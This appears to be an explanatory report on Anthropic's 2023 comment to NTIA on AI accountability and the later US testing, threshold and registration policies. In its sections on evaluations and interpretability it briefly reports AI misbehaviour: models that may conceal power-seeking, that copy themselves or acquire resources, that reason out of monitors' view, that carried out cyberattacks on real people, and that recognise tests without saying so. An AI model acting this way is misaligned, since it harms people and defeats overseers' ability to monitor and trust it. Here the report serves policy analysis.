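# Anthropic's 2023 comment to NTIA on AI accountability policy

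## What the Commerce Department asked and what Anthropic filed

In June 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent the US government a 21-page filing titled *AI Accountability Policy Comment*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, had asked the public how to hold the makers and users of artificial intelligence accountable. Anthropic asked the government to fund better tests of AI models and set a level of measured risk above which stricter rules would apply. It wanted developers to notify the government confidentially before they began building their largest models. It also wanted outside testing to be required before an advanced model's release, and it listed the qualities that outside auditors would need.

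### NTIA, NIST and the request for comment

NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. Most of its work concerns broadband access, radio spectrum and public safety communications, according to NTIA (2023). It can study a question, consult on it and recommend a policy, but it cannot regulate AI developers. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which resulted from the consultation and came out in March 2024, made eight recommendations to the federal government and its agencies. Some agencies would need new legal powers to act on them.

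The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards. In January 2023 it published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process for managing AI risks, and NTIA took its description of trustworthy AI from that framework. Anthropic pictured NTIA as a coordinating body that would set standards with agencies such as NIST. This was a larger role than NTIA had claimed, since it had promised only to use the comments to write a report.

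A request for comment (RFC) is a public notice in which an agency asks questions that anyone may answer. NTIA published this one in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, on 13 April 2023, with a deadline of 12 June. It contained 34 questions about audits, assessments, certifications and other ways of giving outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. They ranged from whether accountability can work without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds to what an audit costs, who should pay for it and how long a developer should keep records. Commenters could skip questions, but NTIA asked them to number their answers and welcomed specific proposals.

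NTIA compared the mechanisms it had in mind to financial audits, which give outsiders a reason to trust a company's accounts. In its later report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the agency wrote that developers and deployers are accountable only if they can assure others that their systems deserve trust and also face consequences when the systems do not.

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) used "AI" for automated decision systems of every sort and discussed their use in hiring, finance, health care, housing and law enforcement. It cited a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools as one example of an existing rule. Only question 5 mentioned large language models, the text-generating systems that Anthropic builds.

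NTIA counted roughly 1,447 comments four days after the deadline. About 1,250 came from people writing on their own behalf, and about 175 came from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. By NTIA's breakdown, industry and its trade associations submitted about 48% of those 175 (some 84 comments, including Anthropic's), nonprofit advocacy groups 37%, and academic and other research bodies 15%.

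### The spring of 2023

On 4 May 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven developers, including Anthropic, would open their models to public testing at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), the White House said thousands of people would take part and called testing independent of both government and developers an important part of evaluating a model. Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI the same day. Anthropic had therefore agreed to one round of outside testing a month before it asked the government to make such testing compulsory.

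On 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about how Congress should regulate AI. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman proposed a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

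Anthropic's filing, some four weeks later, included two of Altman's ideas, capability tests and audits, but did not ask for a licence or a new agency. This overlap makes it harder to trace later policy to the filing. An official who took up either idea in 2023 could have got it from Anthropic or OpenAI. The idea of audits could also have come from the RFC itself, where NTIA had listed mandatory audits among the proposals already in circulation.

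### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic introduced itself as an AI safety and research company and a public benefit corporation, a legal form that it said lets it follow its mission even when doing so does not maximise shareholder value. It described that mission as safety research on large language models, voluntary standards for responsible development, and engagement with policymakers. Anthropic also built "frontier" models, those at or near the highest level of capability of their time, so its own proposals would apply to it. It defended building them by arguing that large models differ in kind from small ones, so safety researchers need large ones to study.

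The filing opens with a summary of recommendations and then takes eleven of NTIA's questions one by one.

| Question | What NTIA asked about | What Anthropic discussed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Informing people how generative AI tools operate | Model documentation, published model values, watermarks, interpretability |
| 7 | Mechanisms that might backfire or burden US developers | Leaks of trade secrets, liability for developers alone, clashing certifications |
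| 9 | Mechanisms already in use | Four kinds of model test and the weaknesses of each |
| 11 | Lessons from cybersecurity, privacy and finance | Secure software standards, two-person control of sensitive components |
| 16 | The AI lifecycle | When to review a model, and how often |
| 17 | Matching accountability to risk | Measured capabilities as the yardstick |
| 20 | Records and documentation | Guidance for customers, notice of large projects to government |
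| 21 | Obstacles to the flow of information | Auditors' access against the risk of theft |
| 24 | Barriers in the private sector | Immature tests, scarce expertise, the burden of supporting auditors |
| 27 | Intellectual property and contracts | Ownership of AI output, antitrust, nondisclosure agreements, whistleblowers |
| 31 | What government should fund | Research on tests and interpretability, computing power for academics |

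Anthropic says the summary also covers questions 30 (the role of government policy), 32 (incentives) and 33 (documentation practices), but it does not link particular recommendations to them. It also leaves open part of question 30, in which NTIA asked which agency should enforce a federal AI law and what resources it would need. Anthropic suggested that NIST handle standards and organise outside testing, but did not name an agency to receive developers' notices or review a model that proved too risky.

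Anthropic did not separately answer twenty of NTIA's questions, including those on AI in public programmes, the lack of a federal privacy law and the cost of audits. One reason is that the filing begins by limiting its recommendations to highly capable, general-purpose models. Anthropic's rules already prohibited customers from using Claude for criminal justice decisions or to determine financial eligibility, which were among the settings that concerned NTIA. The filing offers little guidance on how to audit a hiring tool or a credit score.

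### Basic terms

An **evaluation** is a systematic test of what a model can do, how it behaves or what harm it could cause. Anthropic gave the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from mathematics to US history and law. A dangerous capability evaluation looks for an ability that could cause severe harm, whether the model shows it readily or only after testers work to bring it out. A tester might check whether a model can upload itself to the internet and earn money there.

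**Red teaming** is adversarial testing in which people try to make a model fail or behave harmfully, for example by coaxing it into giving biased answers or dangerous instructions. In external red teaming, these people work outside the company that built the model. Anthropic cautioned that a weakness may still exist even if red teamers fail to extract dangerous information.

NTIA pointed out in 2023 that **audit** had no standard definition. It often meant an outside review of a system at one point in time against accepted benchmarks, but companies also audited themselves. Auditors might work with no help from the company ("black box") or with substantial access to its models and processes ("white box"). Anthropic discussed third-party audits, which are assessments by an independent organisation. In one of them, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center worked with Anthropic to test whether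 its models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help.

A **training run** is the computation that produces a model. For example, a developer might feed a large body of text through a new neural network for weeks until the network can write. A customer who later asks the finished model a question does not start another training run.

A **FLOP** is a floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. The total number of these operations measures the size of a training run. Anthropic suggested 10^26 FLOP as a provisional threshold for a large run. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do that many.

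### The seven groups of recommendations

Anthropic sorted its recommendations into seven groups:

1. Fund research into better evaluations, have companies disclose their methods and results, and develop common standards in the long term.
2. Match the strictness of assessment to a model's capabilities, and halt deployment above a risk threshold if safeguards fall short.
3. Require developers to register large training runs in confidence with their home government before training begins.
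4. Empower third-party auditors who are technically literate, security-conscious and flexible.
5. Mandate external red teaming before a model's release, after building up good options for it.
6. Invest in interpretability research without yet demanding fully interpretable systems.
7. Issue guidance on the safety cooperation that antitrust law allows between AI companies.

The sixth concerns mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that a person can follow. Anthropic hoped that this would one day expose deception or unknown capabilities before a model's release. It called a legal requirement premature because developers could not comply and nobody yet knew how to measure interpretability, so a regulator would have nothing to check. It thought explainability requirements might later be reasonable for models above some capability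 threshold. Anthropic also described itself as a leader in this research, so it had a stake in the public funding it requested, although the proposed grants would have gone to universities and nonprofits as well as companies.

In its seventh recommendation, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what coordination on safety existing antitrust law permits, but did not ask for an exemption. Competitors who agree on how to develop a product may breach that law.

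Several proposals appear only in the answers to individual questions. Anthropic wanted industry and government to design a framework for reporting safety incidents. It suggested requiring a second person's approval before any employee could access or change a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It supported legal protection for whistleblowers who had first exhausted a company's internal procedures. It argued against holding developers solely responsible for every harm, and proposed dividing liability among developers, the businesses that build on their models and end users, according to factors such as how much each had customised the system. This would have reduced Anthropic's own exposure. But elsewhere in the filing, it accepted that carefully drawn liability rules could penalise companies for failing to evaluate their systems and disclose the risks.

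### Two published versions

Anthropic also published a blog post, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, in the week of the filing. The post reproduces the summary nearly word for word, leaves out the answers to individual questions and links to the full PDF.

The third group of recommendations has the heading "Require pre-registration for large AI training runs" in the PDF, but the post's heading uses "Establish" instead of "Require". The points beneath the heading are almost the same in both versions, and both use "establish" there. Still, someone who reads only the post could think registration would be voluntary. The heading on red teaming begins with "Mandate" in both.

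In the PDF's passage on long-term evaluation standards, Anthropic called for a "top-down" set of standards and best practices. Anthropic left "top-down" out of the post but kept the statement that agencies like NIST could set standards that companies would comply with.

In the post, Anthropic cut the interpretability heading to "Advance interpretability research", dropping the PDF's clause about not yet mandating interpretable systems, but kept the point below it that such a mandate would be infeasible. It also added intellectual property to the safeguards for reports of training runs. Both versions tell developers to halt deployment and notify regulators if a model exceeds the risk threshold without adequate safeguards, but only the PDF explains that the notice is meant to enable immediate review and oversight.

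Neither the post nor the PDF's summary gives a size for a large training run. The figure of 10^26 FLOP appears only in the answers to questions 16 and 20.

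## Better evaluations and the case for funding NIST

Most of Anthropic's proposals depended on tests that did not yet exist. A regulator cannot enforce a risk threshold without a way to measure risk, and an auditor needs a sound method for examining a model. Anthropic told NTIA that there was no robust and comprehensive process for evaluating advanced AI systems, and that better evaluations were the first step towards accountability. It warned that many people outside AI companies wrongly assumed that precise tests already existed for any issue policymakers were concerned about.

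Designing a test also involves value judgements about which abilities or harms matter, how to score them and how far to trust the score. Anthropic covered these problems briefly in the filing. Much of the detail comes from its blog post *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), published four months later.

### Four kinds of evaluation

Anthropic divided evaluations into multiple-choice tests, third-party audits, tests that rely on human judges, and tests that AI models write or score.

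Multiple-choice tests ask every model the same questions, which makes scores easy to compare. But people seldom ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so a score may not be a good guide to how the model behaves in use. Anthropic also found that relabelling the options on the MMLU exam from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5%. Some models had probably seen the exam's questions during training, and some companies used prompting methods known to raise the score. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests from more than 450 contributors, varied in quality. Anthropic tried it once and gave up because the tests were slow to run and some contained bugs.

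Anthropic's comment gave HELM, a Stanford project that runs many companies' models through the same tests, as an example of third-party auditing. HELM prompts every model the same way, but Anthropic had trained Claude on a particular dialogue format and found that Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers without it. The uniform prompts, which make results comparable across models, therefore made HELM's results for Claude misleading. HELM could also take months to evaluate a new model. The comment's other example, the Alignment Research Center, was still developing its methods.

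Human judges can hold open-ended conversations with a model, which is closer to ordinary use. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to talk to two models at once and choose the more helpful or harmless reply, then used the choices to calculate Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. It admitted that helpfulness and harmlessness might not be the best qualities to measure. They also conflict, since a model can avoid harm by refusing every request. Results vary with the judges' creativity and motivation. Anthropic grouped red teaming with these evaluations. When red teaming concerns national security, testers with security clearances may not be allowed to tell the developer everything they find.

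Models can write new tests in minutes, while people need days or months. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023), which the filing cites for this method, describes Anthropic research in which a language model wrote true-or-false statements to probe traits such as a desire for power. Anthropic reported 90–100% agreement between humans and the model that the statements tested the intended traits.

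That figure is about the questions and doesn't show whether a model's answers predict what it will do. A model might reject a statement about wanting power and still try to acquire power during a long task. People can also approve every question in a set that leaves out important situations. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* examines a dataset of about 24,500 questions from Perez and colleagues' research and warns that problems in such datasets may make results unreliable. It estimates that 45% of the AI safety benchmarks in one database contain model-written questions.

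Using a model to score answers can also introduce errors. RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how readily a model produces toxic language, relies on a classifier that often mislabels text as toxic. Anthropic noted that the classifier could flag harmless text in African American Vernacular.

### The cost of one bias test

Anthropic's main example of the work involved was the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a multiple-choice test for social bias across nine attributes, including race, religion and gender identity. According to the filing, seven PhD students and a professor spent about 2.5 person-years building it over six months, which works out to a little over 60% of their time on average. Anthropic put the total at about two person-years in its October post.

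Anthropic told NTIA that BBQ, a test for social bias, had no working public implementation, so each company had to program it from scratch. This took one of Anthropic's engineers an uninterrupted week. In all, the company spent months implementing BBQ and comparing it with similar tests before deciding that it measured social bias well.

BBQ gives a bias score from −1 to 1, where 1 means strong stereotypical bias, −1 means strong bias against the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, which the company first took as progress. Then one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. The models had avoided stereotypes only because they gave no useful answers. A regulator who saw only the score could not have noticed this.

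Anthropic's complaint about quality has some outside support. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how researchers drew up 46 best practices for benchmarks and scored several popular benchmarks, including MMLU and BBQ, against them. They found significant differences in quality.

### Looking inside the model

The four kinds of evaluation mostly judge a model by its outputs. Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside it, and Anthropic hoped their work would eventually complement outside testing, as biology supports medicine. Anthropic opposed a legal requirement for interpretability for the time being and warned governments about "explanations" that offer no real, measurable insight into a model. A premature mandate could encourage companies to produce such explanations.

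Anthropic argued that public grants would allow researchers outside the leading companies to do useful interpretability work on smaller models. This is somewhat at odds with its argument that safety researchers need large models to study, since findings from a small model might not carry over to a large one.

By December 2026 Anthropic's own interpretability team had changed its priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss problems. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have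 misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one of the more practical tools. One language model turns another model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a text description. A second model tries to recover the original numbers from that description, and the researchers train the pair to make the recovered numbers match. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation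 as a test but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey does not consider tools of this kind reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Anthropic's objection to a blanket mandate has therefore held up well. More than three years after the filing, one of the best-resourced teams in the field had made full understanding a lower priority. But partial methods are now useful to developers, which weakens the case against narrower rules. A government could require the developer of a highly capable model to report what these methods found before release. Anthropic had allowed for such requirements above a capability threshold.

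### Funding, disclosure and standards

To improve evaluations, Anthropic proposed that governments fund research, including a survey of existing tests to establish which were scientifically valid and for what purpose. In the near term, the law would require companies that deploy AI systems to disclose their evaluation methods and results. In the long term, agencies such as NIST would set standards and benchmarks for companies to follow.

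Disclosing methods matters as much as disclosing results, since two companies can run MMLU differently and get scores that are not comparable. But Anthropic would have let companies withhold material from the public if publishing it would compromise intellectual property or confidential information. It did not say who would receive the withheld material or who would judge a company's claim to confidentiality. The disclosure requirement was partly meant to help researchers see where tests fell short, and they would lose much of that benefit if companies used the exception freely. In its October post, Anthropic suggested a public "AI safety leaderboard" to reward companies that did well, but did not repeat the call for mandatory disclosure.

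Anthropic's long-term goal in the filing was a "top-down" set of standards, but its answer to question 24 urged policymakers not to define "static" ones. These positions are compatible because an agency can impose standards and still revise them often. The warning also applied mainly to the near term, when Anthropic wanted auditors and companies to approach the search for a model's hidden abilities as joint research instead of a compliance exercise.

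Anthropic did not say when the research phase should end or who would decide. Until then, companies would have great influence over the methods used to judge them, a conflict of interest that Anthropic acknowledged. Its experience with HELM shows that a uniform test can measure a model inaccurately even when independent experts design it. In October, Anthropic recommended benchmarks that change over time but carry version numbers. A regulator could then require companies to pass a particular version and replace it once it became outdated.

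### Why NIST, and how much money

Anthropic said NIST was well suited to this work because the agency had spent years measuring AI systems and developing technical standards. Anthropic's main precedent was the Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which NIST independently tests commercial face recognition systems and publishes the results. Anthropic credited these reports with exposing higher error rates for women and people of color, which put pressure on vendors to improve.

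Face recognition is easier to test than a general-purpose model, though. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, so NIST can count mistakes. A general-purpose model has many uses, and testers may not know in advance which harmful behaviours to look for.

Anthropic had been asking Congress to fund this work before NTIA's consultation closed. In *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, published on 20 April 2023, the company presented more money for NIST as a "shovel ready" alternative to ideas such as a new regulator or a pause in AI development. It noted that it had already argued for a better-resourced NIST in testimony to a Senate committee.

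Anthropic's accompanying memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), asked for $15 million and 22 staff positions above the fiscal year 2023 level. NIST had already requested $5 million and an estimated 11 positions of that increase, so Anthropic was adding $10 million and about 11 positions. By Anthropic's count, the full increase would have doubled the number of NIST staff working on AI programmes.

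Anthropic based the request on NIST's past budgets. Congress had last met the agency's AI staffing and funding requests in full for fiscal 2020, which led to 12 new positions at the start of 2021. Staffing levelled off from 2022. The increase NIST requested fell from $25 million for fiscal 2021 to $5 million for fiscal 2024. These figures are approximate because NIST sometimes combined AI with other programmes in its budget documents.

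With the extra money, NIST would catalogue existing tests, check their validity, design new ones and run a voluntary testbed where developers could look for risks before releasing a language model. The request was modest for this much work, since a test like BBQ takes 2.5 person-years and 22 people doing nothing else could build only about nine a year. The request also placed no duties on Anthropic or its competitors, but in June Anthropic went further and told NTIA that disclosure should be mandatory.

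The Senate's fiscal 2024 appropriations bill would have added $68 million for NIST's measurement laboratories and research, and the House's would have added $15 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills*. The House figure equals Anthropic's, but it covered laboratories and research in general, so the match is only weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill. NIST eventually got $10 million to set up an AI Safety Institute, while its overall budget fell by more than 10%, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025).

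Anthropic also asked for public investment in computing power through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers access to it. It warned that a handful of companies with mainly commercial motives would otherwise control the future of AI development. The government started NAIRR as a pilot in 2024, and in June 2026 a House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, had a similar fear that advanced research would happen only behind closed doors at large companies. The National Science Foundation has since launched a centre to widen access to computing power (Kelley, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, September 2026).

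### The AI Safety Institute and its successors

The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after the October 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and a plan for the institute and its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

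This testing resembles the voluntary pre-release testing that Anthropic proposed in its April 2023 memo. But NIST traces the institute to the executive order, and presents the testing as building on that order and on voluntary commitments that leading developers made to the White House. It does not mention Anthropic's filing or memo. Anthropic had asked for a larger NIST programme, not a separate institute. Anthropic's clearest link to the institute is the agreement it signed, which shows that it took part in the testing but not that it persuaded the government to start it.

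The Trump administration converted the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticized censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but CAISI continued to be responsible for testing models under voluntary agreements. The department told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, whereas Anthropic had wanted government-funded tests for deception and autonomy. The department also told CAISI to help industry write voluntary standards, which are weaker than mandatory ones.

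Anthropic continued to lobby for NIST. In May 2025 it joined universities, advocacy groups and others in a letter asking the House to fund the agency's AI work (Public Knowledge, 2025). Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same amount it had given the institute two years earlier. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would make the centre permanent and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call reported that Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, said $20 million was not enough and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

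The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

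In November 2026 CAISSI still had no permanent head. Its budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others thought closer ties to the President might bring it more money.

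CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST's face recognition tests had put pressure on vendors because anyone could read the results. Unpublished tests can still help a developer fix a model, but customers and outside researchers can't use them to compare companies' safety.

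## Risk thresholds and registration of large training runs

Anthropic wanted better tests so that governments could base rules on the results. Registering large training runs would come earlier, before there was anything to test.

### The threshold rule

The proposal has five steps:

1. Governments fund and help develop standard tests for severe risks such as deception and autonomous action.
2. Researchers use this work to define a risk threshold.
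3. The law requires developers to test all models against the threshold.
4. If a model falls below it, existing safety standards are probably sufficient. The developer can deploy the model once someone has verified that it complies with them.
5. If a model exceeds the threshold and its safeguards are insufficient, the developer halts deployment and notifies regulators. Deployment can resume only after someone has determined what safeguards the model needs.

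Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer could presumably still release a model with a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a weapon, if safeguards stopped customers from using that ability. Anthropic wanted models reviewed during training, right after training and again before deployment. It also wanted a new audit if a change to the finished product, such as removing a classifier that filters its output, produced dramatically different test results.

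Anthropic proposed to develop the threshold through "more research and funding", but research can settle only part of the question. One of its suggested tests would measure how far a model shifts the beliefs of a diverse group of people on some topic. Researchers could find that a model changes the minds of 5% or 20% of them, but someone would still have to decide how much influence is too much, and Anthropic did not say who. It also did not say who would judge a developer's safeguards, what would make them "insufficient" or how a developer could appeal.

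Anthropic suggested that, until adequate tests existed, any model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP should be reviewed, but it did not say what should happen if a review went badly. Regulators would therefore have had no threshold for ordering a halt while the science was at its weakest.

An agency needs enough staff to run even good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a later federal blueprint, arguing that its requirement to assess models before release would be effective only if the government's testing centre could keep up with every new frontier model.

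Anthropic's rule also applied only to deployment, so a developer could still let its own employees use a dangerous model, and thieves could steal it.

### Anthropic's own version

In September 2023, three months after the filing, Anthropic adopted a similar rule for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic promised to test for these abilities each time "effective compute" (the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in training methods) grew fourfold.

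The policy was stricter than the filing in one respect, because it committed Anthropic to pausing training, as well as deployment, if a model reached a level before the company had the matching safeguards. The filing had left questions about authority open, and the policy settled them by having Anthropic define the levels, run the tests and judge its own safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development in some circumstances, including when it has a significant lead over competitors. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports.

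This revision strengthens the case for the filing's original approach. If competitive pressure keeps one company from halting alone, a law that binds all of them removes much of that pressure. But Anthropic's later lobbying has supported such a law less clearly. The journalist Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill the company had circulated could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

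### Registering a training run

Anthropic suggested that a developer's notice to its home government could include:

- the model's size and type, such as a language model or one that also handles images;
- the total computing power and the intended completion date;
- a safety plan and risk assessment;
- procedures for monitoring the run and halting it;
- the responsible team members.

The filing's summary adds computing infrastructure to the details developers would register. Anthropic wanted early notice because, it said, new abilities tend to emerge in new and larger models, and some could threaten national security. A government that knew a run would finish in six months could prepare tests or ask about the safety plan. But Anthropic did not propose letting the government refuse a run or demand changes to it, and it did not say how far in advance developers should register.

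Anthropic wanted registrations kept confidential through legal protections against public disclosure and strong security, since a list of every large training run in the country would be valuable to spies and competitors. A company's commitment to register could still be public. Outsiders would then know that the company had promised to report its runs, but could not check whether it had reported a particular one.

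Because each developer would report to its own government, the United States would not automatically learn about runs by foreign companies. The filing does not propose that governments share their registries.

Anthropic wrote that the government "could also explore" stronger measures, including a registry of transfers and uses of advanced AI chips, safety verification of large new training runs, remote or on-site monitoring, and enforcement against developers who did not comply. It said the government might also track exports of the weights and code of models above some capability threshold. Anthropic said that questions remained about how to do this without invading privacy, overburdening developers or harming American competitiveness.

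A chip registry would help find developers who failed to register. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. A developer running H100s at 40% of that speed would need about 32,000 of them for three months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Buying that many chips unnoticed would be hard if sellers had to report each transfer.

### What 10^26 FLOP measures

Developers can estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

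training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model when Anthropic wrote its filing, took about a fifth of that. The threshold probably would not have applied to any model then on the market, including Anthropic's own.

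Anthropic called compute an imperfect proxy for capability and warned that rules based mainly on it would cover too many models or too few. Under the formula, a developer could halve the number of parameters, double the number of tokens and get the same total, but the two models might have different abilities. The formula also leaves out data quality. If a better training method halved the computation needed for the same performance, a model as capable as one at the threshold would need only 5 × 10^25 FLOP and would escape review.

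The number of parameters is an even worse guide. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a trillion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, training it on the same data would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, which may pass on some of the larger model's abilities with little compute. Training FLOP also leaves out the computation a model uses after release to reason about a question, which can greatly improve the answer.

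Anthropic replied that compute could serve as a stopgap until better tests were available. This is reasonable for the threshold rule, since a regulator who can measure a dangerous ability directly has little need for a proxy. But registration comes before training, when there is no model to test. A developer does know roughly how many parameters and tokens it plans to use, so advance notice will have to rely on some measure of planned inputs, whether computation or spending, however good capability tests become.

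### Microsoft and OpenAI

Other companies made similar proposals. In May 2023 Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which called for licensing highly capable models. Its suggested licence conditions included advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments and extensive testing before release. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated the licensing that Altman had proposed to the Senate and also supported registration.

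Anthropic asked for less than either company, since licensing would let the government refuse permission. Before Anthropic filed its comment, Microsoft had also proposed advance notice, so that idea's presence in later policy is poor evidence of Anthropic's influence. The 10^26 figure is more distinctive, but it is a round number just above the training compute of the largest models of 2023, and others could have chosen it independently. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, used it as an example of a possible threshold.

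### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than five months after the filing. Under the order, the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop powerful "dual-use" models, defined as those that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Until the department wrote its own definition, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data.

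The order required companies to report ongoing and planned training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red teaming. It also covered owners of very large computing clusters. This went beyond Anthropic's firm recommendations and was closer to the chip tracking it had raised only as a possibility. The order gave the government no new power to stop a training run or a release.

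The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. In January 2024 the White House said it had begun using this authority to obtain reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require the reports every quarter and have them cover training runs planned for the following six months. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

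The order is the closest match in American policy to Anthropic's registration proposal. It combined the same number with reports to the government on planned training. But the text does not credit Anthropic, and by then the Commerce Department had several sources for both ideas.

### California and New York

California's legislature had already tried to go further with SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators then turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over the bill.

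Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. No developer has to give notice before training, and the state cannot block a release.

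SB 53 gives some legal force to a company's own commitment to pause, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can remove a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in 2026.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 contained a rule much like Anthropic's, prohibiting the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law uses the same 10^26 trigger, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

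### The federal bills of 2026

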